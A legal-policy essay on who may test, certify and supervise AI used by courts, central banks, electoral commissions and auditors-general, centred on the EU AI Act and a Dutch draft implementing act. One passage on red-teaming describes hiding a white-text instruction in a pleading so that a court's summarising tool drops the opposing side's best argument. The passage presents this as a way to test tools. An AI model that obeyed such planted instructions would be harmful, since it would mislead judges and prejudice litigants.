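# Who may lawfully test and certify AI used by courts, central banks, electoral commissions and auditors-general

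## What independence protects and how testing can threaten it

Most democracies keep some public bodies free of government control. Judges take no orders on how to rule, and a central bank sets interest rates without the finance minister's consent. An electoral commission counts the votes that may remove the government from office. An auditor-general tells parliament how ministries spent their money. The term "independent body" covers all four, wherever the law protects them from government instructions. "The executive" means the government of the day, with its ministries and the agencies it directs. Independent bodies have begun to use AI, and someone has to test whether it works.

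Suppose a court wants to buy an AI tool that summarises case files. The only public body in the country with the engineers and computers to test it belongs to the interior ministry, which defends deportation orders before the same court nearly every week. If the ministry's engineers test the tool, a party to those cases could influence what the judge reads about them. The court could test the tool itself, but then the person facing deportation would have only the court's word that the summaries leave out nothing important.

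Using AI to summarise case material can raise questions of judicial independence. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report of 16 July 2025, Margaret Satterthwaite (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, warned that a summary that omits or plays down a piece of evidence may lead the judge to disregard it. She found it extremely hard in practice to separate tools that only assist from tools that interfere. A Council of Europe draft of 5 December 2025 on generative AI in courts tries to draw that line. According to Giovanni Canzio (2026), in *Indagini e giudizio fra regolamento (UE) 2024/1689 (AI Act)*, the draft permits structured summaries and excludes the weighing of evidence and the assessment of a witness's credibility. But cutting 3,000 pages to ten already involves some weighing.

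Courts also use AI for more routine work. Satterthwaite collected examples of programs that produce transcripts, sort incoming cases and remove names from documents. In Pakistan, researchers were running a randomised trial in 2025 comparing judges with and without a purpose-built assistant, JudgeGPT. Central banks use AI to forecast inflation and to analyse the reports that commercial banks file with their supervisors. An electoral commission can use it to find duplicate names on a voter roll, and an auditor-general can use it to find unusual payments among millions of ledger entries. The executive has a stake in every one of these tasks. It litigates in the courts and borrows at interest rates the central bank sets, its members stand in the elections, and the auditor-general reports on its spending.

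### The layers of assurance

"Testing" covers several activities that give outsiders very different degrees of power. The case-file tool would undergo most of them.

The company that developed the tool tests it before the sale. EU law calls this company the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The court is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The provider might run the tool on a few hundred old files and count the invented facts and the missing ones. It knows its product best, but it also picks the files and wants to sell the tool. Satterthwaite cites a study published in June 2025 in which legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers (hallucinations) between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. The products date from 2024, so the rates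 are old, but outside researchers measured them. A court that relies on the seller's figures doesn't have that check.

Some laws therefore require a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a system meets the legal requirements for it. Sometimes the provider may do this alone, and sometimes an outside body must do it. In EU law, an outside assessor that a member state has approved for this purpose is called a "notified body". Who does the assessment matters most for what the EU AI Act of 2024 calls high-risk systems, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a system meets a stated standard. For example, a private laboratory might certify that the case-file tool leaves out no more than a given share of the relevant documents in a standard set of files.

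Accreditation is the official confirmation that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial, and the executive often has a role in it. Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, which has applied across the EU since January 2010, requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body and treats accreditation as an exercise of public authority. The accreditor may be a company, as the United Kingdom's is, but the government appoints it. The EU regulation requires accreditors to be independent of the laboratories they assess and of commercial pressure, but it does not list pressure from ministers. A court can therefore hire a private tester with no ties to the ministry and still depend indirectly on an office that answers to the government. The accreditor has less power over the court than a ministry that runs the tests, because it never sees the court's files, but it can still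 suspend a laboratory's accreditation, even if no other laboratory knows how to test legal software.

Other checks come after the purchase. Under EU law, a market surveillance authority is a public body that checks AI systems once they are on the market or in use and can order corrections. An audit systematically examines a system, or the organisation using it, against stated criteria. An auditor of the case-file tool might ask whether judges still open the original documents, which laboratory testing could not reveal. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. A red team could hide an instruction in white text in a party's pleading to omit the other side's best argument, then check whether the tool's summary omits it. Satterthwaite notes that language models are open to manipulation and that sophisticated litigants might exploit this to game the programs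 that sort and manage cases.

Whether a test threatens independence depends on which layer it belongs to and who performs it. An accreditor, or a laboratory that tests with invented files, needs little from the court. But a surveillance authority that can order corrections, or an auditor who reads real usage records, can interfere in the court's daily work.

### How a tester gains influence

A tester's most direct power is to withhold approval. A ministry that tests a court's AI can do this through delay, without formally refusing. The court's backlog grows while it waits, and judges who recently ruled against the ministry may wonder whether the two are connected. Providers replace the model inside a product every few months, so if each new version needs a fresh certificate, the tester regains this leverage with every replacement.

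The choice of test criteria is a subtler threat. To score a summary, a tester must decide what a good one contains, which is partly a judgement about which facts matter in law. If the interior ministry's engineers rewarded brevity in asylum appeals, a tool tuned to score well would learn to trim the evidence about conditions in the country of origin, which is often the longest part of the file. Every judge who used the tool would then read less of what the appellant filed, even though no official had commented on any case. Measurement goes further in Chinese courts, where, according to Satterthwaite, AI tools monitor and evaluate judges' decisions in the name of standardisation and give judges a reason to conform to what the model recommends.

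A tester may also see too much. Tests on invented files show only part of how a tool behaves, so a thorough tester will want records of real use, including what the judge asked, what the tool answered and which draft the judge discarded. Those records can reveal much of the judge's reasoning. In *MacKeigan v Hickman* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada protected a judge's right to refuse to tell the executive or the legislature how and why the judge reached a conclusion. A ministry that holds the usage logs could learn this without asking the judge. The exposure is at least as serious for other institutions. A central bank's logs may contain an interest-rate decision before it is announced to the markets, and an auditor-general's may contain unpublished findings about the ministry whose engineers are reading them.

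Finally, a ministry can influence a testing laboratory without issuing an instruction, by funding it, lending it engineers and deciding on their promotion. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered similar ties. Austria's data protection commission was formally free from instructions, but its managing member was a federal official and its office belonged to the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department. The court found that these links broke the requirement of complete independence. By the same reasoning, a clause forbidding instructions is not enough to make AI testers independent while the ministry still employs them.

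A ministry that builds the tool itself needs none of these routes. In February 2025 a Warsaw court sent the Court of Justice questions about the SLPS, the program that assigns cases to Polish judges. According to the questions, as reproduced by EU Law Radar, the justice minister developed the generator and issued the rules it operates under. The official notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, also records the complaint that judges were assigned without knowledge of the source code or any way to verify how the algorithm worked. Satterthwaite reports that one draw gave 56 cases to a single judge while others received few or none. The SLPS draws lots and does not learn from data. An uneven draw does not prove manipulation, but without access to the code nobody outside the ministry could rule it out. The dispute is therefore an argument against both ministerial control and leaving a system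 untested.

### Two legal yardsticks

No court has set a general rule on who may test a judge's AI. Two older judgments, one Canadian and one European, come closest to providing the principles for one.

In *Valente v The Queen* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether judges of Ontario's provincial court were independent enough to satisfy the constitutional right to a fair trial, although the province's attorney general ran much of the court's administration. It named three essential conditions of independence: security of tenure, financial security, and the court's institutional independence in administrative matters that bear directly on the exercise of its judicial function. The third condition is the one relevant to AI. The Canadian Judicial Council's 2026 paper *Why Judicial Independence Matters* lists the matters under exclusive judicial authority: assigning judges to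 cases, scheduling sittings, controlling case lists, allocating courtrooms, and directing court staff in judicial operations. The Council adds that the list is not closed and that electronic case management and digital records may add new functions to it.

This reasoning extends easily to the case-file tool, since a government that may not decide which courtroom a judge sits in can hardly decide which pages the judge sees. The argument is a good one, but it goes beyond what the judges decided in 1985. They upheld the Ontario arrangement, including the attorney general's role, and considered wider administrative autonomy for courts desirable but not constitutionally required. *Valente* therefore protects a core and leaves much of court administration outside it. EU law draws a similar line with the phrase "judicial capacity", which covers what courts do as courts but not their ordinary administration.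 A program that books meeting rooms would fall outside the core, and a ministry could probably test it without infringing judicial independence. The judgment also concerns who controls a function, not who may examine the equipment. And the Canadian Judicial Council consists of chief justices and associate chief justices, who have an interest in reading their own powers generously.

The European judgment is stricter. *Commission v Germany* (Court of Justice, 2010, case C-518/07) concerned the authorities that supervised how private companies handled personal data. A 1995 EU directive required these authorities to act "with complete independence". The German states had placed theirs under state scrutiny, which in principle let the government influence their decisions or even cancel and replace them. Germany argued that the directive required independence from the companies being supervised,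 not from the rest of the administration, and that the scrutiny served only to keep the authorities within the law.

The Court of Justice accepted that this was the aim but still found a breach. A government may have its own interests in a data case. It may be a partner in the project, want the databases for tax collection or policing, or wish to favour a company that matters to the local economy. The mere risk of political influence was enough for a breach, because a supervisor that knows how its overseers tend to decide may fall into line in advance, which the Court called "prior compliance", and because a guardian of rights must be above any suspicion of partiality. The EDPS (2010), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, had intervened in the case on the Commission's side. It concluded that a supervisor must not be part of government, because the government may itself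 be an interested party.

Much of this applies to the interior ministry and the case-file tool. The ministry's engineers would say, as Germany did, that they check only whether the tool works, and they might mean it. Under the reasoning of the 2010 judgment, the arrangement would still fail, because a court that expects trouble over its next certificate may choose the tool or settings it thinks the ministry will like.

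As a precedent, however, the judgment has a narrower reach. It interprets three words in a data protection directive, and the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, repeats them. The standard does not automatically apply under a law on AI testing that contains no such words. The judgment also protects the supervisor from the government, whereas the court in the example is the body under supervision. It would support a demand that whoever supervises the court's AI be free of ministerial control, but it does not exempt the court from supervision.

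### Why the body itself should decide, and what it still owes

Satterthwaite makes the fullest case for judicial control. She argues that judges should decide whether to use AI in judicial systems and which tools to use, and that they should be in charge of any innovation that might affect their decision-making. Her first concern is capture. An executive that wants to control its courts has an obvious reason to seek influence over their AI tools, because a tool can shift thousands of decisions without an order that anyone could appeal against. AI can also change ideas of justice without anyone noticing. A system that draws on past patterns may pull judges towards the usual answer in cases that call for an unusual one, and this worries her most where state actors who want to control judges dominate the tools. She also worries that private suppliers may cite trade secrets when judges ask how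 they trained a system.

Institutions run by judges have moved in the same direction. Judicial councils, which usually include a large share of judges, govern judges' careers or court administration in place of a ministry. In a report put before its general assembly in Paris in June 2026, the European network of these councils, the ENCJ (2026), argues that information technology, until recently only a support tool, is now inseparable from the judiciary's fundamental values.

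A special rapporteur's recommendations do not bind states, and Satterthwaite's own evidence shows a practical weakness in the position. She cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which up to 44 per cent of judicial staff had used AI for work, but only 9 per cent of respondents said their organisation had issued guidelines on it. Courts employ few people who can test a language model, and judges cannot make up for this by checking each output themselves. Satterthwaite calls the idea that they can "the myth of verification", because some systems do not allow such checks, and where they do, a judge who repeats the tool's work saves no time. Someone therefore has to examine the tool before judges use it, and a court without engineers will have to find them elsewhere.

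Her recommendations allow for outside testing. She asks judiciaries to run pilots, work with technologists and consult widely, and she wants key information about judicial AI made public so that litigants can challenge it legally and civil society can oversee it. She reserves the decision to adopt a tool for judges, but she does not ask that they alone test it. An outside laboratory can report a tool's error rate without taking that decision away from them.

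The main objection to anything more exclusive is that independence never exempted institutions from accountability. The Canadian Judicial Council calls accountability the essential counterpart of independence, and points to open hearings, published reasons, appeals and the oversight of judges' conduct. In *Commission v Germany*, the Court of Justice found it inconceivable that data protection authorities should be free of all parliamentary influence. Parliament could define their powers in law and require them to report, and the courts could review their actions. The same court held in *Commission v ECB* (2003) that the European Central Bank's independence did not exempt it from EU anti-fraud law.

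Courts can fairly say that they already account for themselves in public, case by case, but this works less well for the errors of an AI tool than for those of judges. An appeal court sees the judge's reasons and has no cause to look for a document that the tool's summary left out. If the tool omits the same kind of document from every file, each judgment may still read well on its own. Finding the pattern requires comparing many summaries with the original files, and a single appellant has neither the files nor the means to do that.

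## What the EU AI Act requires of AI in courts and elections

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides the checking of a court's AI tool between the tool's provider, the court and a public authority. The provider assesses the tool before selling it, and no outside body has to approve it first. The court then considers how its own use of the tool could affect people's rights, and the authority can examine the tool once it is in service.

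Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act to delay them. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), entered into force on 27 July. For the high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, which include some court tools, it moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, but not the market surveillance rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Member states therefore need a market surveillance authority in place more than a year before those duties apply.

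The Act applies to tools already in service on 2 December 2027 only once their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The grace period applies to a type and model, so a company that sold one unit to one court before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the unchanged design to others. Few language-model products will keep the same design throughout the grace period, and a new underlying model would probably count as a significant change.

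### Which court tools are high-risk

An AI assistant that reads the parties' submissions, finds the applicable law and drafts a judgment would fall under Annex III, point 8(a). This point covers AI systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, explains that these systems are covered because they can bring bias, error and opacity into judging, and because the final decision must remain a human activity. The recital excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments.

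The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed guidance on where that line falls. It was published on 19 May 2026 and remains a draft in early December. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's reading.

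On that reading the drafting assistant is clearly high-risk. The Act joins research and application with "and", but the Commission treats either one as enough, and the assistant does both. A promise that a judge will review every draft makes no difference, because a system's class depends on its intended purpose. The tool must also be for a judicial authority or someone acting on its behalf, such as a court-appointed expert. Point 8(a) does not cover tools for judicial administration, for administrative bodies that decide cases, such as competition authorities, or for the parties' lawyers. A law firm's research program is therefore outside point 8(a) unless its maker also offers it to judges.

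It is less clear which tools are high-risk when they only prepare material for a judge to read. A program that finds past cases by keyword is a search engine and is not high-risk, but one that reads the facts of the case and suggests relevant precedents is. A tool that picks out and summarises the relevant legal aspects of a text is also likely to be high-risk, which would cover many tools that summarise case files. Yet the European Commission does not treat a system that builds a chronology from the evidence as high-risk, because in its view the system organises material without analysing it. That is hard to accept, because a chronology leaves things out just as a summary does.

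Article 6(3) exempts systems within point 8(a) that pose no significant risk. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or do preparatory work. A program that sorts incoming claims into contract and inheritance cases qualifies, but loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible. A program that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists facts the draft does not address also qualifies, if it does not suggest how to address them. The drafting assistant is too close to the decision to qualify.

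No system that profiles people can use these exceptions. A program that flagged judgments departing from a court's usual pattern could not use the exception about past decisions if it evaluated each judge's behaviour, because that would be profiling the judges.

The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must document its reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus removed the provider's short summary of its grounds from the registration form, so a litigant who looks up a court's tool in the database will learn which exception the provider relies on but not why the provider thinks it applies.

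### A court that buys a drafting assistant

If a court buys the assistant from a software company, the company is the provider and carries out the conformity assessment. Under Article 43(2), it uses the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The company checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and confirms that it designed the product and monitors it as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

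No notified body takes part in the assessment. The European Parliament and Council confirm in the Omnibus that only biometric systems, among those in Annex III, currently involve such bodies. The new list of codes defining what a notified body may assess includes none for court tools, so a laboratory could not become a notified body for them even if a court wanted it to. The court can still hire a private laboratory, but the Act gives the laboratory's report no special standing.

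This arrangement removes one danger to independence, because a ministry cannot hold up a certificate that the law does not require. But it leaves the court relying on the seller's own accuracy figures. Common technical standards would at least settle what the seller has to measure. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, on quality management in the provider's organisation. Until the others appear, each company can largely choose how to show that a drafting assistant is accurate enough. Article 43(6) lets the Commission introduce outside assessment for court tools later, through a delegated act.

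As deployer, the court must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the assistant, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Article 27 also requires it to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. The court must describe how and how often it will use the assistant, which groups of people this may affect, what harm could follow, how humans will oversee the assistant, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

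The court sends the result of its impact assessment to the market surveillance authority, which does not have to approve it, and a summary goes into the public part of the EU database. Outsiders can read the summary, but the court does not have to test anything. It can use the provider's information to fill in the section on harms, and may rely on an impact assessment the provider has already made. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, writes the template, so an executive body drafts the questions that judges answer about their own tool, though it does not approve the answers. The Omnibus also allows courts to reuse parts of the assessment they make under data protection law.

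### A court that builds its own

If the court's own engineers write the assistant instead, the court is both provider and deployer. The same applies if it pays a contractor to write the software and puts it into service under the court's name. The court then prepares the technical documentation, runs the internal control, signs the declaration of conformity and assesses the effect on fundamental rights. The judges keep full control and no company can cite trade secrets against them, but the institution that wants the tool is also the only one that checks it before use.

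Under Article 25, a court that gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose, such as drafting judgments, becomes the provider of the resulting system, even if it writes no code. The Omnibus spells out that the original supplier must then give the court sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. These duties do not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A court that plans to adapt a chatbot should therefore read the supplier's terms first, because it may otherwise have to assess a product whose supplier owes it very little information.

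A justice ministry could also build the assistant and supply it to the courts, since the Act does not forbid this. The ministry would then be the provider and would assess its own product, even if it regularly appeared before the judges who used that product. The Act sets strict conditions of independence for the authority that supervises court tools, but none for the provider. Any objection to a ministry acting as provider would have to be based on constitutional law or the EU's general guarantees of judicial independence.

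### The supervisor and "judicial capacity"

Article 74(8) sets those conditions. According to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, member states must give the supervision of point 8 systems to a data protection authority, or to another authority that meets Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for the police. Those articles require "complete independence", the words at issue in *Commission v Germany*, so the standard of that 2010 judgment also applies to AI supervision. The authority must have its own staff and budget, and its members may not take instructions and must have terms of at least four years. A government may still appoint the members, but an ordinary department under a minister's orders could not qualify.

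Where the authority's tasks require it, a provider must give it full access to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, if necessary through a remote connection. The authority can also obtain source code on a reasoned request if it needs the code to judge conformity and other tests have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Under general EU product law, it can carry out inspections and order a product to be corrected or withdrawn. Most of these obligations fall on the company when a court buys its AI assistant, but a court that builds its own is the provider and may have to give the authority access to its data, which may include old case files and judges' drafts.

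Under Article 74(8), market surveillance must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or otherwise interfere with them when they act in their judicial capacity. The Act does not define "judicial capacity", but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also uses the term. Under Article 55(3) of the GDPR, data protection authorities have no competence over the data processing of courts acting in their judicial capacity.

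The Court of Justice explained the phrase in *X, Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022), case C-245/20. Z represented X in a case before the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court. At the hearing, they found that a journalist had documents from the file, including X's personal data. The court had lent them for the day so that reporters could follow the proceedings. X and Z complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which replied that it had no competence.

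The Court of Justice agreed with the authority. It held that judicial capacity extends beyond deciding a particular case to all data processing in the course of judicial activity where outside supervision could, directly or indirectly, influence the judges' independence or weigh on their decisions. The court found that lending papers to the press met that test. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, outside supervision of such choices would be liable to undermine judicial independence in general.

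The Court will probably give the phrase an equally broad meaning under the AI Act, because the wording and purpose are the same and in some countries a single authority will apply both laws. But the GDPR removes the authority's competence altogether, while Article 74(8) leaves it competent and restricts what it may do. The article borrows Articles 41 to 44 of the police directive and omits Article 45, which contains that directive's own exclusion of courts. The next paragraph, on the EU's institutions, does exclude the Court of Justice in its judicial capacity, so the legislators could have written a full exclusion for national courts too. Such an exclusion would make little sense, because every court tool in point 8(a) assists with judicial work and member states would be appointing an authority with hardly anything to supervise.

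It makes more sense to separate the product from its use. The authority could examine the company's training data, repeat its accuracy tests on invented files and order it to fix a defect, but could not read a judge's prompts and discarded drafts or ask why the judge accepted a suggestion. An order to withdraw a faulty assistant from every court in the country would be a harder case. The authority would say it was dealing with a defective product, while judges with hundreds of half-finished drafts might reply that the order affected their work, at least indirectly. The Court of Justice is unlikely to settle the point before the duties start to apply in December 2027.

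The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power to supervise the providers of AI systems built on their own general-purpose models, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the model behind it. It makes an exception for point 8 systems "as regards the administration of justice". The independent national authority therefore supervises a large AI company's drafting assistant for courts, even though the AI Office supervises the company's other products. The exception covers only systems on the high-risk list. If the same company sells courts a transcription tool, which the draft guidelines place outside point 8(a), the AI Office supervises the company and the national authority supervises the court. The AI Office would have little to enforce, because few of the Act's duties apply to a transcription tool. If the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system,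 the national authority must assist it.

### Software that assigns cases to judges

The Act's categories fit case assignment least well. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that assigns cases by specialisation, workload and holiday schedule, which it calls an ancillary administrative activity and places outside point 8(a). That could change if the system also made legal assessments, such as whether the court has jurisdiction or whether a single judge or a panel should hear the case.

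This is probably the right reading of point 8(a), because choosing a judge is not researching facts or applying law to them. The reasoning is less convincing. Recital 61 excludes administrative tools from the high-risk category only if they do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, and the choice of judge can affect a case a great deal. Even if a tool assigns cases by workload and specialisation, an official who controls its settings could mark a judge as overloaded to keep a politically sensitive case away from that judge.

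Under the AI Act's classification, assigning cases to judges counts as administration, so nobody owes a conformity assessment or a fundamental-rights assessment under point 8(a). For data protection supervision, however, assignment would very likely count as judicial under the broad test in *X, Z*, because an outside authority that examined how cases reach judges could influence their independence. The Canadian Judicial Council also regards assignment as judicial. A data protection authority therefore probably could not inspect the data processing behind the software. Poland's SLPS only draws lots and may not meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but an AI successor that balanced workloads would also escape the high-risk duties if it kept to the criteria in the Commission's example.

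The answer could still depend on how the software works. A program that reads each new claim to match it to a specialist judge does some of the sorting that the draft treats as inside point 8(a) but exempt under Article 6(3), so its provider would have to register it and document the exemption. The provider would not have to do either if the program relied on labels typed by a clerk.

Annex III also covers employment. Point 4(b) includes systems that allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate performance. If judges count as workers, a program that gave urgent cases to the judges with the fastest records might be high-risk after all. However, Article 74(8) does not require the supervisor of point 4 systems to meet the standard set for data-protection authorities. An assignment program could therefore be more intrusive than a drafting assistant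 but come under a less independent authority. The Commission could correct this by adding case assignment to point 8 through a delegated act, if it found the risk comparable to that of the systems already listed there.

### Elections

Point 8(b) covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people do not encounter directly, such as software that plans a party's rallies. Typical high-risk examples are a chatbot that argues for a candidate and an app that recommends a party to a voter.

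An electoral commission's main tools are not intended to influence votes. For that reason, the European Commission's draft places automatic ballot counting outside point 8(b) when the system only recognises and tallies marks on paper. The draft gives no example of software that searches a voter roll for duplicate names, but the same test excludes it too, because such software is meant to correct the roll and voters never see its output. If it confused people with similar names and removed thousands of eligible voters, it could change the result of a close election. It would still fall outside point 8(b), which depends on a system's intended purpose rather than its actual effect.

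Some less sensitive tools may also count as high-risk. The Commission reads "voting behaviour" to include whether people vote at all, and the classification does not depend on who uses the system. An electoral commission's chatbot would therefore probably be high-risk if it were used to try to persuade young people to vote, but not if it gave neutral information about polling stations and opening times. The draft also mentions redrawing constituency boundaries as a way of influencing an outcome, but it does not explain whether that covers a neutral boundary commission, or whether voters encounter a new map "directly".

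For the few tools that point 8(b) covers, an electoral commission has weaker protection than a court. The national authority must meet the same standard of independence, but Article 74(8) protects only judicial authorities from interference. The exception from the AI Office's powers also covers only the administration of justice. If a large AI company uses its own model to build a chatbot for an electoral commission, the AI Office supervises the company, but the commission, as deployer, remains under national supervision.

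In practice, then, the Act leaves the accuracy of counting and voter-roll software to national election law.

### Central banks and auditors-general

Annex III is an exhaustive list, and very little in it concerns central banks or auditors-general. None of its eight areas covers inflation forecasts, interest-rate decisions or the analysis of reports from commercial banks. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, but the draft guidelines exclude those that assess only companies. A system that a central bank uses to rate companies before accepting loans to them as collateral therefore falls outside point 5(b).

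Central banks appear in the Act mainly as supervisors. Under Article 74(6), the authority that supervises a financial institution normally also supervises the high-risk AI the institution uses in its financial services. In several countries, that authority is the central bank. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the European Central Bank under the Act because the bank is an EU institution.

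Central banks and auditors-general can become deployers of high-risk AI as employers, for example when they use it to screen job applicants. Article 74(8) does not apply to those systems. The supervisor of those systems need only meet the Act's general requirement to act independently and impartially, which a government agency may be able to do. Recruitment tools are far from the core work of either institution, but a government would have some reason to influence who joins the audit office if it could.

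AI that an auditor-general uses to search for unusual payments falls outside Annex III. This may differ in countries where the audit office is also a court. The Commission cites *Associação Sindical dos Juízes Portugueses* (2018), a case about the pay of judges at Portugal's Court of Auditors, for its definition of a judicial authority. Under its draft, a body counts as a judicial authority while it adjudicates, but not while it exercises administrative powers. Point 8(a) could therefore cover AI that helps an audit court decide whether an official must repay public money, but it would not cover software the court uses to prepare its annual report to parliament.

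## Supervision from within the judiciary: the Netherlands, France, Spain and Brazil

Article 74(8) of the EU AI Act requires an independent supervisor for court AI and lets each member state choose one. The Netherlands, France and Spain propose to place the supervisor inside the judiciary or in the council that governs it. This follows data protection law, where recital 20 of the GDPR suggests entrusting the supervision of courts' judicial work to "specific bodies within the judicial system". Brazil has given a similar role to its National Council of Justice.

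All four arrangements keep ministers from supervising judges' software. The drawback is that judges, or officials who work alongside them, check the tools their colleagues use and sometimes the tools they use themselves.

### Two Dutch supervisors

The Dutch proposal is the most detailed. On 20 April 2026 the government announced a six-week public consultation on a draft act to carry out the EU regulation, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*. The national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), would supervise most of the high-risk list, including AI meant to influence elections, but not court tools under point 8(a). Article 2.2 assigns supervision of AI used by the district courts, the courts of appeal, the Supreme Court and two specialised appeal tribunals to the Procurator-General at the Supreme Court.

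The Procurator-General leads a small group of lawyers who write independent advisory opinions for the Supreme Court before it rules. Despite the title, the role does not include running the prosecution service. The appointment is for life, up to a retirement age, and the justice minister cannot give the Procurator-General instructions. The Procurator-General already has some oversight of judges, and can handle certain complaints about their conduct and ask the Supreme Court to dismiss a judge.

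The Council of State, which advises the government on bills, would have a separate arrangement. Its Administrative Jurisdiction Division hears final appeals in fields such as asylum and planning, and under Article 2.2 the president of the division would supervise its AI.

The government explained in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026), that it made this choice so organisations would deal with supervisors they already know. Both officers already supervise data protection in the courts' judicial work. But the two specialised tribunals currently supervise their own data protection through their boards, so the AI draft would give them an outside supervisor.

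Other supervisors would not be independent of the bodies they supervise. The Procurator-General would supervise the AI used by their own office, and the division's president would supervise a division whose work they direct. This is hard to reconcile with the "complete independence" that Article 74(8) demands, which means independence from the supervised body as well as from the government. The president may be independent of ministers but is not independent of the judges who use the tools.

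The government's letter is inconsistent on this point. Its main text lists the administration of justice among the fields where the AI Act sets special requirements for the supervisor's independence. The annex omits it from the same list and, on the courts, adds only that supervision must not impair their independence. The government could argue that both officers qualify because they already act as data protection supervisors, and Article 74(8) accepts data protection authorities. But this holds only if a court president counts as a data protection authority in the full sense, which the Court of Justice has not decided.

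Point 8(a) of Annex III also covers AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Article 2.2 of the draft lists only courts and the Procurator-General's office, so the draft names nobody to supervise an arbitration institute's AI drafting assistant.

### What Article 2.5 takes away

The draft appoints the two supervisors but removes most of the powers that an authority such as the AP would have. The largest deletion is all of chapter 3, on inspection and enforcement.

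Under chapter 3, an authority appoints inspectors, who may use the general powers of Dutch administrative law to enter premises, demand information and copy records. They need an examining magistrate's permission to enter a home. They may also obtain an AI system under a false identity. The authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, or carry out the order itself and charge the company for the work. It can also impose fines up to the ceilings in Article 99 of the AI Act. For a company, these are €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most breaches of the high-risk duties, whichever is higher. The Procurator-General could not fine a court for skipping its fundamental-rights impact assessment, although the AP could fine a benefits agency for the same omission.

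Article 2.5 also disapplies parts of two EU regulations. Three paragraphs of Article 74 of the AI Act go. They concern annual reports to the European Commission, the remote use of inspection powers, and joint investigations with other authorities. The cuts to the EU's market surveillance regulation of 2019 are more serious:

| Provision of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 | What it provides for |
|---|---|
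| Article 11(1) and 11(7)(b) | The duty to make sure that companies correct faulty products, and to verify that they have done so |
| Article 11(6), (8) and (9) | The use of evidence and findings from other member states, and work in EU networks of authorities |
| Articles 16 and 19 | Orders to correct, restrict, withdraw or recall a product, with stricter rules for serious risks |
| Article 20 | The EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products |
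| Articles 22 and 23 | Requests to authorities abroad for information or enforcement |
| Article 28 | Refusal to let a product through customs |

Some of these deletions do no harm. The Procurator-General has little reason to stop court software at the border. Fines on courts would mostly move money between public accounts. A supervisor who could send inspectors into judges' chambers would pose the danger that Article 74(8) is meant to prevent.

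But Article 2.5 removes the supervisor's powers entirely, even over companies that supply the courts. Suppose a software company sells a drafting assistant to the district courts and knowingly overstates its accuracy. If the AP supervised the product, it could fine the company, but the Procurator-General could neither do so nor ask the authority in the company's home country to act under the mutual assistance rules. Judicial independence does not require this leniency towards a vendor. A narrower clause could have withheld the powers only where the supervised party is a court.

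The draft could be read to exclude a vendor's product, because Article 2.2 refers to AI systems "of" the courts and the government's letter describes systems that the courts develop and use. Under that reading, no authority would supervise the product under point 8(a), since the draft names no other authority for that point.

It is also doubtful whether a national act can disapply provisions of an EU regulation, which apply directly in every member state. The Dutch government would need authority from Article 74(8) itself. That is plausible for an order that would interrupt judges' work, but it is much harder to see how an annual report on banned practices could interrupt that work.

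### What power is left

The Procurator-General would keep the powers that come directly from the AI Act. Article 2.2 allows every designated authority to use them, and Article 2.5 does not affect the rest of Article 74, including the rights of access to a provider's documents, data and source code. Courts would still have to submit their impact assessments. The Procurator-General would also still have the general duty to check products on an adequate scale, through documents and, where appropriate, laboratory tests.

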